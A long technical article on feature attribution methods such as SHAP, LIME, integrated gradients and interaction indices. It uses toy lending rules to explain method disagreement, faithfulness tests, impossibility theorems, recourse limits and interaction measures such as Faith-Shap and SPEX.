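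Software settings can change what a score measures without the user noticing. To save time, SHAP users sometimes replace the background data with a few representative cases from a clustering program. Hwang and colleagues found that this made results much more consistent between runs but moved them away from the results for the full training data. On the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-data results was roughly three to eight times as large as with randomly drawn background cases. They point out that a compressed background defines a different quantity to estimate, so the difference is not necessarily an error.

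### How far the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists usually counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top inputs, or gave those inputs a different order or different signs. All but one thought the sizes of the contributions could not be compared across methods, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a total.

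The researchers then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For each pair of methods, they measured the overlap between the top inputs, agreement on their order and signs, and the correlation between whole rankings. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so the two methods tended to put the inputs in opposite orders for those defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has twenty inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

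Random sampling probably explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the results to settle or far more than earlier work had recommended. Some of the disagreement follows from the methods' definitions. Plain gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly on COMPAS, but they measure different things. For the applicant at (1, 1) under the either-suffices rule, plain gradients give 0 and 0, while integrated gradients give 40 and 40. More worryingly, in an online study, 86% of responses showed practitioners either falling back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve a disagreement.

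Recent work on credit models suggests that SHAP and LIME agree better on which inputs matter than on their order. Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of several models on 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. LIME's top input, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings come from 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so the exact positions are uncertain. In a credit case study, *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME agreed on the sign of the effects of loan duration and loan amount. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME found positive effects in the youngest groups and negative effects in several older groups, while KernelSHAP found effects closer to neutral outside the youngest groups.

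Pratama and Tseng also report that SHAP's contribution for income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases, which they call close to a coin flip. They attribute this partly to income affecting different loans differently. But the additive rule, under which more income always raises the score, would produce a similar figure if about half the applicants earned more than the background average. The figure is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is unreliable about the direction of income's effect.

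SHAP's ranking of the inputs can also change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model and the person fixed, and repeated the calculation with different random samples of 100 background cases. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On German Credit, the usual top input kept its place in about 96–97% of runs, so the problem depends heavily on the data. The contributions themselves changed little, but when several inputs have nearly equal contributions, a small change can reorder them. This matters if a lender reports only the top few.

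Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested what happens when developers group age, a continuous input, into bands. KernelSHAP's contribution for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six test conditions, while LIME's did in only two. But LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs, and that noise could hide a real change, so the result doesn't show that LIME is more robust. The rankings of the inputs hardly changed.

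With a transparent model, researchers can check an estimate against a known answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a check on a health model whose overall input importances can be computed exactly. KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the exact importances rose from 0.72 with 25 explained samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's levelled off at about 0.63, so its slopes appear to measure something different from the model's own importances.

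### Testing an attribution

Most complex models have no exact list to compare an explanation with. Researchers instead test an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents the model, by changing inputs and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three widely used tests.

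Infidelity treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the score will fall. If each change resets one input from 1 to 0, it is

average over inputs of (φᵢ − fall in the score when input i is reset)²

and lower values are better. The general version allows other changes, including changes to several inputs at once. The other two tests use only a set R of inputs that the explanation picks out, such as the top two:

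- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the selected inputs should support the score on their own.
- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the score should depend on the selected inputs.

An explanation for the applicant at (1, 1) might select only income. Under the either-suffices rule, income alone keeps all 80 points, so the sufficiency result is 0, the best possible. Removing income also leaves the score at 80, so the comprehensiveness result is 0, the worst possible. Under the both-needed rule, both results are 80, which is the worst for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness. The explanation is the same under both rules, but sufficiency measures whether income is enough, while comprehensiveness measures whether it is necessary.

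Minimising infidelity can also conflict with completeness. Resetting either input under the both-needed rule lowers the score by 80 points, so contributions of 40 and 40 each differ from that drop by 40, and the infidelity is 40² = 1,600. Contributions of 80 and 80 would have an infidelity of zero but would add up to twice the applicant's score. Ranking methods by single-input infidelity therefore penalises Shapley values for satisfying completeness, which they do by design.

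Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three tests can reverse each other's rankings. They construct a model with four inputs, each 0 or 1, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the score. The case to explain has every input at 1 and scores 20. Resetting the inputs to 0 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compare three possible attributions, labelled A, B and C here, and take the two inputs with the largest contributions in each as the selected set.

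| Attribution | Contributions | Selected inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity ranks A above both B and C, but sufficiency ranks B above A, and comprehensiveness ranks C above A. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also disagree about the order of B and C. These reversals are possible because the effects of single inputs don't determine the effects of pairs. Inputs 1 and 2 individually cause the largest falls in the score, but without the other inputs, the two together support only 1 point, while inputs 3 and 4 support 6.

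The proof shows only that such conflicts are possible. None of the three attributions adds up to 20, so none consists of the Shapley values for this case. Evidence on how often such conflicts occur in practice is mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found strong correlations between the rankings of explanation methods produced by several faithfulness tests, including sufficiency. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) ranked the features that language models cited as reasons for their answers, once by how necessary they were and once by how sufficient. The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35 for one task and between 0.38 and 0.87 for another.

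Shanklin and colleagues think the conflicts would remain even with more accurate measurement. They take faithfulness to mean that an explanation's claim about the model is correct, but a list of contributions doesn't settle what the claim is. It could be a prediction of score changes, a ranking, or a set of inputs sufficient for the result. They rewrite eight existing tests in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the comparisons. They argue that an explanation's purpose should guide these choices, and illustrate this with notices to refused credit applicants. The running example supports them, since better measurement could not make income both necessary and sufficient under the either-suffices rule.

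### Rebuilding attribution from first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and gives zero to unused inputs, its scores must equal the gradient times the change in the inputs, plus a remainder. With an added stability condition, they can bound the remainder by how curved the model is, so the result is most informative for nearly linear models. Under the both-needed rule, multiplying the gradient at (1, 1) by the inputs gives 80 and 80, and the remainder has to subtract 40 from each to reach 40 and 40.

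They keep only linearity and start from the simplest model they can find, which outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. For this model, an input gets credit if its value lies within the rectangle's range, and more credit if the rectangle places little restriction on the other input. They then approximate a complicated model by many small rectangles and add up the attributions. As the rectangles shrink, the contribution of income becomes

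∫₀¹ f(I, p) dp

which is the average score at the applicant's income over all payment histories. This is the height of the partial dependence curve if every payment history is equally common. For the applicant at (1, 1), each input gets 60 points under the additive rule, 40 under the both-needed rule and 80 under the either-suffices rule.

These numbers distinguish the three rules for this applicant, but they are average scores and don't divide the applicant's score among the inputs. If a model used only income, payment history would still get a contribution, equal to the average score over all incomes. The result also depends on how the researchers chose to credit the first rectangle, and they show that other choices lead to other existing methods. The framework therefore replaces a debate about axioms with one about how to credit simple cases. That debate may be easier to settle, but the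 model still doesn't determine the answer.

Sarpong and Commey instead propose standardising how researchers report attributions. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that many disagreements come from five choices: how to represent an absent input, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule by which some methods pass contributions backwards through a network. They offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Hwang and colleagues want researchers to repeat the calculation and report how much the results vary. A lender following both proposals could still report 40 points for income, but would also have to state which reference it used and whether income kept its rank when it repeated the calculation.

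## Why one attribution fits many decision rules

For the applicant at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 40 points to each input under all three lending rules. But if the applicant loses their income, the score becomes 40 under the additive rule, 0 under the both-needed rule and 80 under the either-suffices rule. Someone who knows only the two contributions can't tell which score will result.

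A little algebra shows how much the list leaves open. Let a be the score with good income alone and b the score with a good payment history alone, and keep the scores of 0 and 80 for the other two applicants. Switching income first adds a points, and switching it second adds 80 − b, so its Shapley value is

½ × [a + (80 − b)] = 40 + (a − b)/2

The attributions depend only on the difference between a and b, so every rule with a = b gives 40 and 40, whether both scores are 0, 17 or 80. The attributions therefore don't determine b, which is the score the applicant would get after losing their income.

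With more inputs, even more decision rules fit the same attribution. Ten inputs give 1,024 ways to mix the applicant's values with the reference values. The model produces a score for each mix, and the Shapley formula reduces those 1,024 scores to ten numbers.

The sign of a contribution can also mislead readers about whether raising an input would raise the score. Suppose a model uses only income. The score rises steadily from 0 at zero income to 80 at £60,000, then falls by one point for every further £1,000. An applicant on £80,000 scores 60, which is just enough for a loan. Income contributes +60 compared with an income of zero, but earning another £1,000 would lower the score to 59 and lead to a refusal.

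Changing the attribution method would not fix this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model uses a single input, any method that satisfies completeness and gives zero to unused inputs must assign the whole difference to that input. The derivative, −1 point per £1,000, has the right sign here. The +60 is a correct comparison between £80,000 and nothing, but it doesn't predict what happens just above £80,000.

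### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The paper treats an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls with income within £5,000 of the applicant's current income. The null hypothesis is that it rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The investigator sees only the contributions and uses some procedure, which may involve chance, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

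Two numbers measure how good the procedure is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models whose score rises, of correctly keeping the null hypothesis.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models whose score falls, of correctly rejecting it. This is a statistical term, unrelated to a score's sensitivity to an input.

The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any procedure based on its output,

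specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An investigator who ignores the model and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time already reaches this limit, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. So no way of reading the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Linearity here only has to hold for models that add up separate functions of each input. In those models, an input's contribution must depend only on its own function.

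The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the reference includes cases outside the range under study, such as people whose income differs from the applicant's by more than £5,000. The second is that the possible models include some that behave in the specified way near the applicant and follow straight lines further away. ReLU networks meet the second assumption because their outputs consist of linear pieces. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the tree-based models that many banks use.

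The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but give the same contribution. For example, both models could use only income, with the applicant earning £50,000 and a reference income of £20,000.

| Income | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 20 | 20 |
| £45,000 | 55 | 65 |
| £50,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| £55,000 | 65 | 55 |

Straight lines connect these scores. The contribution of income is 60 − 20 = +40 in both models, although a raise would help the applicant in one and hurt them in the other. The falling model still reaches 60 because its score climbs by 1.8 points per £1,000 between £20,000 and £45,000, compared with 1.4 in the rising model. The same method works if the reference is a set of background cases, but the slope of that line then has to produce the right average score over those cases. Conversely, raising the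 rising model's score at £20,000 to 50 would reduce the contribution to +10 without changing any score within £5,000 of the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any two local behaviours an investigator wants to tell apart, there are two models that differ in exactly that way and have the same attribution. This is stronger than showing that two different models can share an attribution, which would be true of any kind of summary. They apply the result to choosing whether to raise or lower an input, and to checking whether a model responds to an input it should ignore. They also criticise a 2021 analysis of cancer trials for concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

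### Worst cases and trained networks

The obvious objection is that this is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity have to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that no lender would train, so a procedure without a guarantee could still be right nearly all the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case. In one version, the models have the form ax² − x, where a varies from model to model, and the input is x = 1. The slope there is 2a − 1, so the output rises with x when a is above 1/2. Suppose the reference values average zero and their squares average m, which is between 1/2 and 1. The contribution is then a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only if a is above 1/(1 − m), which is greater than 2. For any a between 1/2 and 2, the contribution is negative even though increasing x would increase the output. If a follows a standard normal distribution,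 it falls in this range about 29% of the time. For a broader family with other powers of x, they report wrong signs between 25% and 50% of the time. These are among the simplest curved models, but the researchers chose the distribution of a, and real training might produce a different mix.

To address this experimentally, they trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether higher values raised the output on average and whether the output varied more than usual. Then they tried to predict both answers from the contributions, using 40 different cut-offs.

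SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did better with each input's minimum as the reference than with zeros, but often stayed close to chance with either. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case, did much better on some tabular tasks and failed on others. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the slope at a case to predict well how the output changed nearby.

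These tests concern small changes around a case, while SHAP compares the case with a population, so a defender of SHAP could fairly say they are the wrong tests for it. The results don't show that SHAP divides scores incorrectly, but they are good evidence against using its contributions to predict the effects of small changes, at least in neural networks. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so it remains uncertain how often such predictions would fail for a typical credit model.

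### What the investigator already knows

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the score is a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value, so dividing the contribution by that difference gives the weight. For the additive rule, this gives the correct weight of 40 for each input. But an auditor who did the same for the both-needed rule would also get 40 for each, and would wrongly predict a score of 40 for someone with good income and a poor payment history. The auditor can rely on this method only if they already know that the model is linear.

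Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) build this prior knowledge into their definition of an informative explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the models the investigator considers possible and keep those that give the applicant the observed score. An explanation is trivial if all the remaining models would produce it, and informative if the ones that would produce it form a less complex class than the remaining models as a whole.

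To measure complexity, they use the ability of a class to fit random labels. Take n random cases x₁ to xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model whose outputs match the labels best. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average result over all such cases and labels:

average of [largest value, over models f in the class, of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)]

Suppose an investigator knows that a lender uses one of the three lending rules. For the applicant at (1, 1), all three rules produce contributions of 40 and 40 relative to (0, 0), so these contributions don't show which rule the lender uses. With (1, 0) as the reference, each rule produces different contributions, so the investigator can identify the right one.

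An explanation can also rule out some models without being informative. A zero gradient for one applicant excludes only the decision trees with a threshold exactly at that applicant's values, and the remaining trees form a class as complex as before. Günther and colleagues fill part of the gap left by the impossibility theorem by proving that SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general. They also prove that it is informative for trees of small depth, but a boosted credit model is equivalent to a single, much deeper tree.

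The researchers conclude that common explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer states that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. This conclusion is stronger than their proofs support. Their measure depends only on which models are possible, but training makes some of them much more likely than others. An investigator with good reason to expect a smooth model can learn something from an attribution even if it comes with no guarantee.

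Using more references also adds information. In the model whose score peaks at £60,000, the contribution of income relative to £85,000 is 60 − 55 = +5, which shows that earning £5,000 more would lower the applicant's score by five points. Repeating this for every possible reference would recover the whole curve. But each new reference requires running the model on it, and the investigator could read the score directly from that run.

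In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should supply the missing information along with the explanation. In one example, they plotted a heart disease model's SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, but when the researchers changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The plot could therefore mislead a reader into expecting a higher predicted risk if this patient were older. It leaves out how changing age can also change the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise.

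In an additive model, each contribution depends only on its own input, so the plot follows the prediction. For other models, the proposed card adds two lines to the plot, showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the developer varies age for each of the similar patients. The plot is a reasonable guide to how the model responds to age in this group when the lines are close together, but not when they are far apart. The card also reports how much the contributions vary within the group, which limits how much the predictions can vary. For instance, if a model uses only two inputs, and their contributions stay within 3 and 2 points of an applicant's, every score in the group is within 5 points of the applicant's score. These additions seem worthwhile, though most of the improvement comes from varying the input directly.

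### Credit for an input that makes no difference

Shapley values can even be zero for the input that decides a case and larger for an input that has no effect on it. A fourth lending rule shows this.

| | Poor payment history | Good payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Poor income | 50 | 90 |
| Good income | 60 | 60 |

An applicant with good income and a poor payment history scores 60 and gets a loan. A better payment history would not change the score. Losing their income would reduce it to 50, and the lender would refuse the loan.

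If the background consists of the four extreme applicants in equal numbers, the average score is 65. Fixing income first lowers the average to 60, and fixing payment history then changes nothing. Fixing payment history first lowers the average to 55, and fixing income then raises it to 60. The contributions are therefore

- income: (−5 + 5)/2 = 0
- payment history: (0 − 10)/2 = −5

Anyone who took these numbers as measures of relevance would conclude that only payment history mattered to this applicant. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because payment history affects the scores of people with poor income, and SHAP includes those scores in its averages even when the applicant has good income.

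This rule is odd, since more income lowers the score of people with a good payment history. But a decision tree with two tests can represent it, so the problem doesn't require a complicated model. SHAP is also informative for shallow trees, in Günther and colleagues' sense, but its values can still mislead someone who assumes that a larger value means a more relevant input.

One repair replaces the contributions with a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the others. For this applicant, the set contains only income. Another repair keeps Shapley's formula but applies it to a quantity that is 1 if a group of inputs guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Income then gets 1 and payment history gets 0, as they should. Both repairs require ruling out every exception to a guarantee, which can be very hard for a large model.

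The modified Shapley values also fail to distinguish the three original rules. For the applicant at (1, 1), they give each input ½ under all three. The sufficient sets distinguish the either-suffices rule, under which either input alone is enough, from the additive and both-needed rules, which need both inputs. But they don't distinguish those two rules from each other.

### Advice that has to jump

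Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a different limit that applies to every method that outputs one number per input, whether or not the numbers have a meaningful sum. This includes counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar application that would have had a different result, because the changes needed to reach that application can also be listed as one number per input.

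An attribution method provides recourse if, whenever an applicant could make a change that improves the result enough, the method points towards such a change. A method is robust if its output is a continuous function of the application, so a small enough difference between two applicants can't make the output jump. The theorem is that for some continuous models, no method has both properties.

The either-suffices rule shows why, if each applicant can raise only one input, by at most 0.5.

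| Applicant (I, P) | Current score | With income +0.5 | With payment history +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 29.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 29.6 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

The applicant at (0.3, 0.1) can reach 60 points only by raising income, and the one at (0.1, 0.3) only by improving payment history. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the advice has to jump from one input to the other. Applicants can change only one input, so the advice can't be a mixture, and everyone on the line has an option that works, so it can't shrink to zero. As a result, two almost identical applicants get different recommendations.

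Fokkema and colleagues illustrate their proof with the score x², where x can be negative. People whose x is far enough below zero can raise their score enough only by lowering x, and people whose x is far enough above zero only by raising it. A recommendation that varies continuously with x must therefore be zero somewhere in between, which means it recommends no change to someone who could have succeeded by moving in either direction.

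They also give an example inspired by one author's failed attempts to submit a photo for a Dutch transport card. Their model accepts a picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat maps. Changing the picture as the maps indicated would have had no effect, although making the background darker could have got it accepted.

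When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first, which seems right for someone who needs a loan. They suggest listing several options instead of one. The applicant at (0.2, 0.2) would then learn that either change is enough, and neighbouring applicants would always share at least one option. Some simple models also avoid the conflict. If applicants can change any input, and every application on a straight line between two approved ones is also approved, then pointing to the nearest approved application satisfies both properties. The additive rule meets this condition, but the either-suffices rule doesn't, because it approves applicants at (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.75) and rejects the one halfway between them, who gets only 48.75 points.

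### Running the model instead

The lender can find out what score the applicant at (1, 1) would get if they lost their income by running the model once on (0, 1). More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on enough cases to answer it.

They work out the cost for one type of question. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether changing p inputs by up to δ can raise the output from zero to at least ε. The investigator tries n random changes and checks whether any of them raises the output. If the output can't change by more than L per unit of input, the probability of detecting such an effect is

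1 − [1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p]^n

and there are no false alarms. In their example, the model has ten inputs and L is 1, and the investigator looks for a 1% change in the output when the inputs change by up to 5%. Roughly 20,000 runs detect the effect more than 90% of the time. That may sound expensive, but calculating SHAP values for one person can take several times as many.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that change together. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one input, but 20 inputs would need about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy that treats the model as a black box can do much better in the worst case. The formula also assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, so direct testing requires some prior knowledge. Direct testing works well for narrow questions from people who can run the model, which the applicant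 usually can't.

There is a good case against judging a model by attribution alone. Attribution describes what influenced individual cases, but it gives no reliable basis for predicting how the model will treat very different ones, and developers might learn just as much by studying the model's results on test data. It may still help with debugging, where developers need to decide what to test first.

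In the usual version of SHAP, the dummy axiom guarantees that an input that never changes the score gets a contribution of exactly zero. A contribution clearly larger than the sampling error therefore proves that the model uses the input somewhere. This can reveal, for example, that a model uses postcode when it was supposed to ignore it. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations doesn't allow this inference, because it can give large contributions to inputs the model ignores. In addition, a contribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input. Under the fourth lending rule, income got zero even though the applicant's loan depended on it.

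## Measuring how inputs act together

The applicant at (1, 1) gets contributions of 40 and 40 under all three lending rules because Shapley values average away how the effect of one input depends on the other. An investigator can measure that dependence with four runs of the model. The pairwise interaction of income and payment history is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For the three rules, this gives:

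- Additive: 80 − 40 − 40 + 0 = 0
- Both-needed: 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +80
- Either-suffices: 80 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −80

The same formula can be written as [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]. The first bracket is what good income adds for someone with a good payment history, and the second is what it adds for someone with a poor history. Under the both-needed rule these gains are 80 and 0 points, and under the either-suffices rule they are 0 and 80.

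With a positive interaction, an applicant who is weak in both inputs may gain little from improving only one. With a negative interaction, one strength can often replace the other, so a second strength adds less. But a negative sign can also mean an effect reverses. The fourth lending rule, with scores of 50, 90, 60 and 60, has an interaction of 60 − 60 − 90 + 50 = −40. Good income raises the score by 10 points for people with a poor payment history and lowers it by 30 points for people with a good one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, built such a reversal into a simulated credit model, where the effect of credit utilisation can change direction with the age of the credit file.

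An auditor who knows the interaction as well as the two contributions can recover what the contributions alone leave out. Suppose the reference scores 0, the contributions are 40 and 40, and the interaction is −80. The applicant with both strengths then scores 40 + 40 = 80. The interaction means that this is 80 less than the sum of the scores of the two applicants with one strength, so those scores add up to 160. Because the contributions are equal, the two scores are also equal, and each is 80.

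### Separate terms and joint terms

With more inputs, groups of three or more can also have joint effects. The general form is

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … 

with a constant, one term per input, one per pair, and so on up to a single term for all the inputs together. Any function can be split this way, but not in only one way, since points can move between the terms. Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, settles the split for inputs that vary independently. It requires every term after the constant to average zero over each of its inputs. The constant is then the average score, and an input's own term is its partial dependence curve minus that average.

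If the four extreme applicants are equally common, the both-needed rule becomes

80IP = 20 + (40I − 20) + (40P − 20) + 80(I − ½)(P − ½)

The terms for the applicant at (1, 1) are as follows.

| Rule | Average | Income alone | History alone | Joint term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Both-needed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Either-suffices | 60 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 80 |

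Shapley values divide each joint term equally among the inputs in it. Income gets 20 points under the additive rule, 20 + 10 = 30 under the both-needed rule and 20 − 10 = 10 under the either-suffices rule. SHAP gives the same contributions with this background. Someone who sees only the 30 can't tell how much of it comes from income alone and how much from the joint term with payment history.

The comparison can also use a single reference applicant. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use a formula called the Möbius transform. With F(T) again as the score when only the inputs in T have the applicant's values, the joint term of a group S is

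a(S) = Σ over groups T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × F(T)

For two inputs, this is the pairwise interaction. The terms of all the groups within S, including the empty group, sum to exactly F(S). For the either-suffices rule and the reference (0, 0), the terms are 80 for income, 80 for payment history and −80 for the pair.

### What the interaction indices preserve

An interaction index keeps its list of terms short by reporting only groups up to a chosen size, often pairs, so it must either drop the effects of larger groups or move them into smaller ones. Suppose the lender adds a third input, job stability J, and the rule becomes 80IPJ. An applicant with 1 on every input scores 80, all of which comes from the three inputs acting together. The main indices report this 80 differently when they stop at pairs.

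| Index | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all six | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 26.7 | 40 | 200 | Ordinary Shapley values for single inputs |
| Banzhaf interaction | 20 | 40 | 180 | Equal weight for every state of the other inputs |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 26.7 | 80 | Completeness, and exact terms below the largest size |
| Faith-Shap | −13.3 | 40 | 80 | Completeness, and the closest fit to the other scores |

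The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible states of the other inputs. Its single-input values already add up to 80, so the pair values are in addition to that total. *InstaSHAP* describes a later variant, n-Shapley values, that restores completeness. In this example, they equal the Faith-Shap values.

Shapley–Taylor keeps the exact terms for smaller groups and divides everything else among the largest groups it reports. Faith-Shap chooses its numbers so that they predict the score for every mix of the applicant and the reference with the smallest possible weighted squared error. For an applicant with two strengths, it predicts 2 × (−13.3) + 40 = 13.3 points, which is closer to the true score of 0 than Shapley–Taylor's prediction of 26.7. But to get this closer prediction, Faith-Shap gives each strength a contribution of −13.3 even though it can never lower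 the score, which would be hard to explain to an applicant.

Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair reduces output by 0.2 units through poor cooperation. All eleven together form 55 pairs, so they produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0 units. Shapley–Taylor assigns zero to every person and every pair, although a group of five would produce 3 units. Faith-Shap assigns about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

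Only the Shapley value satisfies its axioms for single inputs, but many indices satisfy them when they are extended to groups of inputs, so each index needs a further requirement to single it out. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists the axioms that single out each one. Faith-Shap seems better for predicting scores, and the Shapley interaction index seems better for adding pairs to an existing SHAP report. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values necessarily adds complexity, and having to choose between these indices is an example.

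### Finding the few interactions that matter

A model with 23 inputs has 253 pairs of inputs and 8,388,607 non-empty groups. For a single reference, computing every pairwise interaction takes 1 + 23 + 253 = 277 runs if the other inputs are fixed at that reference, but 8,388,608 runs if each interaction is averaged exactly over all the states of the other inputs.

Combining inputs into blocks reduces the number of model runs needed. Sudjianto and Burakov put credit limit, balance and utilisation into one block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit and changing one alone would create an impossible record. Six blocks need 64 runs per reference. However, the results don't show interactions between inputs in the same block.

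Language models make the problem much harder, because every word can be an input, and a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on the observation that a few interactions often drive a model's output. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately treat "never" and "fails" as positive, while the SPEX method finds that the two words work as a pair.

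SPEX replaces selected words with a placeholder and records the model's output for each selection. It then looks for the large coefficients of a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient per group of words. A coefficient counts as positive when an even number of the group's words is visible and negative when the number is odd. SPEX chooses the selections so that many coefficients are added together into a few sums. When one coefficient dominates a sum, changing the selections in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the group. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy signals. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums it appears in, which can reveal more coefficients.

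Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting list predicted the model's output for 10,000 random selections of words from each text. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. These are the results for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Words in the review | Approximate model runs | Average terms found | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
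|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The perfect result in the first row is unsurprising, because a 14-word review has only 16,384 possible selections. The last row is more impressive, because SPEX used about 82 terms out of an enormous number of possible ones. SPEX's advantage also depends on the task. On questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX scored 0.48 and LIME 0.43. On another set of questions, with 32 to 63 sentences as inputs, a conventional index that covered every pair scored 0.59, slightly better than SPEX's 0.57. SHAP often scored below zero, but Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output, not to predict the output for random selections.

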